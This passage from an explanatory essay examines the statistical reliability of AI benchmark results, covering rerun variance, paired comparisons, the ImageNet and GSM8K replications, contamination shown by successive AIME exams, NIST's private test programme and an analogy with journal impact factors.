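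Item-level results also make run-to-run variation easier to measure. Five runs of a 100-question test produce only five totals, which are too few for a good estimate of their spread. But each of the 100 questions has five answers, and averaging the spread over all the questions gives a much steadier estimate. In Wang's example, the variance of this estimate is about 500 times smaller than that of the estimate from totals.

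Reruns are more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. In a paired comparison, the between-item variance measures how much one model's lead varies from item to item. This is often small because models trained on similar data tend to do badly on the same questions. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually added more uncertainty to the difference in scores than the choice of questions did.

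On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a lead between models that solve about half of the problems has to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing or reruns. Pairing or averaging over many runs alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

Enough runs can make even a trivial lead statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B has a 61% chance. Many runs would show that B is better. But if each model answered every question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score 100%.

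### New versions of ImageNet and GSM8K

The best-known experiment with new test items predates today's language models. By 2019, researchers had been testing image-recognition models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years, and the models might have become adapted to those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built a second test of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took the photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

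Scores fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. With 10,000 photographs the margin of error is at most about 1 point, so chance can't explain the drop. But the order of the models hardly changed. The original leader fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third, while the model that had been fourth came first, also with 72.2%. AlexNet, an influential early model, was 64th both times.

A straight line predicted the new scores well:

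$$\text{new score} = 1.11 \times \text{old score} - 20.2$$

A 1-point lead on the old photographs became about 1.1 points on the new ones. If later models had done better only by adapting to the old photographs, their leads should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to how Recht's team had matched the two sets. The team measured how recognisable a photograph was by the share of workers who agreed with its label, and chose new photographs with similar shares to the old ones. Each share came from only about ten workers, so it was partly due to chance. The original photographs had already been selected for clarity, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr and were less clear on average. A new photograph with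 a high share was therefore more likely than an old one to have got it by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to having one pile of coins that always land heads and another of fair coins. If someone tosses every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads each time, those coins match the rigged ones until the next toss. The equivalent of that next toss was a new check with 40 workers per photograph. On average, 85.2% agreed with the labels of the original photographs and 80.7% with those of the new ones. After correcting for this, they could not explain 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the original 11.7-point drop.

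A similar experiment with language models had less uniform results. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems. It is public, so some of the problems may have ended up in the models' training data, which researchers call contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style.

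They took care to make the two sets equally hard. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible, people solved 4.4 new ones and 4.1 old ones on average.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, much more than the roughly 3 points that chance could easily produce with tests of this size. The strongest models scored about the same on the old and new problems. The losses were mostly in certain families of models, such as Phi and Mistral, and in some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Such uneven losses can change a ranking much more than the fairly uniform drop on ImageNet did.

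Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K problems also tended to lose more points on the new ones, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K. But Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems, so a model that has memorised some answers may also be able to solve problems it hasn't seen.

### Successive AIME papers

The AIME supplies 30 new problems every year, and nobody has to write them specially for AI models. A model released before the exam can't have trained on its questions. *MathArena* (2025), which describes a project that tests models on recent maths contests, reports that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results would suggest. It attributes the difference to contamination.

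Hochlehnert and colleagues tested small models on both papers, averaging ten runs for each. These are some of the results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2 7B | 53.0% | 41.0% | −12.0 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 52.3% | 39.0% | −13.3 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 37.0% | 30.3% | −6.7 |
| LIMR 7B | 30.7% | 7.8% | −22.9 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | −6.4 |
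| s1.1 7B | 19.0% | 21.0% | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B Instruct | 15.7% | 10.7% | −5.0 |

Among these seven models, LIMR fell from fourth place to last and the other six stayed in the same order. LIMR's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers to practice problems. Oat-Zero 7B, another model trained this way, fell from 28.0% to 8.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues believe that such models had been fitted too closely to the older tests. In the full table, only s1.1 scored higher in 2025.

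A drop between two exams of 30 questions is weak evidence about any one model. R1-Distill 7B's score changed by −13.3 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points that comes mostly from the choice of questions. Testing more models doesn't solve this, because they all take the same two exams and the second may be harder. Some models fell much further than others with similar scores, which is more informative, but even LIMR's extra loss is based on only a few questions.

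*VeRA* (2026) provides better evidence of contamination than a comparison of two exams because it avoids the difference in difficulty by testing models on new variants of the original problems. Sixteen models scored an average of 7.1 points lower on the variants of AIME 2025 and about twice that on the variants of AIME 2024, which had been in circulation for longer. On a less widely used benchmark of similar difficulty, the average fell by only 1.0 point, so the variants weren't generally harder than the originals. Variants constructed by other AI models gave similar results, with drops of 12.8 and 15.1 points for 2024 and 6.9 and 6.3 for 2025.

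Rewording a question without changing the problem is a milder test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models largely kept their order on reworded questions, but that the original scores may overstate what the models can do.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) has results for three successive AIME papers. The table shows how many of the 30 problems each of four small models solved at least once in 4,096 attempts:

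| Model | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 24 | 21 | 21 |
| Model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | 26 | 22 | 23 |
| Model trained by the paper's own method | 24 | 26 | 28 |

With so many attempts, luck in the answers matters little, so most of the changes must come from the questions. The last model tied for the lowest score in 2024 but was clearly first in the next two years. Mathstral was one problem ahead of Qwen in 2024, one behind in 2025 and two ahead in 2026. Differences that small are almost useless for predicting which model would do better on the next paper. All four models did at least as well in 2026 as in 2025, so scores don't always fall on newer papers.

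### Test data that stays private

Public questions are new to models only until developers train on them, so some evaluators keep theirs secret. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). An organisation can provide an unpublished data set and a task, and NIST will measure how well leading models perform the task. A developer can submit a model to see how it compares with others on the same data.

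The first three tests use images. NIST has published results for one example model, each with a 95% interval. The number of trials comes from NIST's *AITE Overview* and the scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower is better in all three:

| Task | Trials | Measure | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
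| Checking reported variants in a human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.5606 | 0.5492 to 0.5721 |
| Recognising public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.0688 | 0.0309 to 0.104 |

The interval for the genome score shows that the example model did worse than random guessing, which has an average error rate of 0.5.

The road map, also from NIST (2026), has four phases and calls for hundreds of tests. NIST plans a leaderboard that will include measures of uncertainty. NIST's *FAQs* warn that, with so few tests at present, nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. Keeping a test secret prevents contamination, but the test is still a limited set of items, and a developer could still submit many versions of a model and publicise the best result.

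Test questions are harder to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to companies such as OpenAI to test their models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but held back a few finished ones in case the companies did.

### Next year's impact factor

A journal's closest equivalent to a second test is its next impact factor. The 2025 impact factor covers papers from 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 one covers papers from 2024 and 2025. New citations to the 2024 papers are a little like a rerun, but the papers are a year older. The 2025 papers are a little like new questions, though the journal may also have new editors or cover different topics. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any change in the impact factor is luck.

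Small journals' impact factors vary more from year to year, as expected for averages of fewer papers. Koelblinger, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Size matters!*, studied 4,792 science journals that had an impact factor every year from 2005 to 2017. For each journal, they divided the standard deviation of its impact factors by the mean. This ratio was typically 0.30 for the smallest quarter of journals, with fewer than 53 papers a year, and 0.16 for the largest quarter, with about 190 or more. If a small journal and a large one both had a mean impact factor of 3.0, the standard deviation would typically be about 0.9 for the small journal and 0.5 for the large one.

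Sampling theory predicts a somewhat larger contrast. Every journal in the top group had at least 3.6 times as many papers as any in the bottom group, so its standard error should be at most about half as large, other things being equal. The contrast may be smaller partly because impact factors rose over the period. A journal whose impact factor climbed steadily from 2.0 to 3.2 would have a ratio of 0.15 even without any luck, and publishing more papers wouldn't reduce that.

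Size also only moderately predicts a particular journal's variation. The correlation between the two was −0.42, and among journals with very many citations, larger ones were no more stable than smaller ones.

Koelblinger and colleagues also cite a study by Amin and Mabe, who found that impact factors changed by about 40% on average from 1997 to 1998 for journals with fewer than 35 papers a year, and by 18% for those with more than 150. By their calculation, impact factors of 1.50 and 1.24 were not significantly different for journals with 140 papers.

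Publishers announce rises in impact factors without such warnings. Clarivate's blog singled out *CA: A Cancer Journal for Clinicians* for the largest rise of 2017, from 187.040 to 244.585. The journal published 29 papers that year, and removing its most cited paper would have lowered its average by about 68.

The number of papers can also change from year to year, whereas the number of questions stays the same when a model retakes a test. If a journal's citations stay at 600 while the number of papers falls from 200 to 150, its impact factor rises from 3.0 to 4.0. For this reason, Kiesslich, Weineck and Koelblinger (2016), in *Reasons for Journal Impact Factor Changes*, separated the effects of citations and paper counts for 49 journals whose impact factors had changed by at least 3.0 in a year.

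### The cost of new questions and the loss of old models

Writing good questions can take far more work than running the models. The MathArena team spent about $2,000 on usage fees to test more than 50 models on several contests. For GSM1k, writers drafted 2,108 problems. A second person reached the same answer for 1,419 of them, and 1,375 of those passed a final quality check. Zhang and colleagues then dropped 170 to match the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K.

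Those were school problems, but evaluators now need harder ones because the best models solve nearly all of the AIME. Specialists often have to write and mark these harder questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), about MathArena's later work, describes tests that require full written proofs for problems from contests such as the Putnam competition and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The team had an automated system mark the solutions to USAMO 2026 and then reviewed every one by hand. USAMO has only six problems, so if a model solved half of them, the standard error from the choice of problems would be as much as 20 percentage points.

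Old models can also become unavailable. Recht and colleagues could test a decade of image-recognition models because other researchers had published the code. A company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw it, and then nobody outside the company can rerun it or give it new questions. Outsiders can still bootstrap the model's recorded answers, just as they can bootstrap a journal's past papers.
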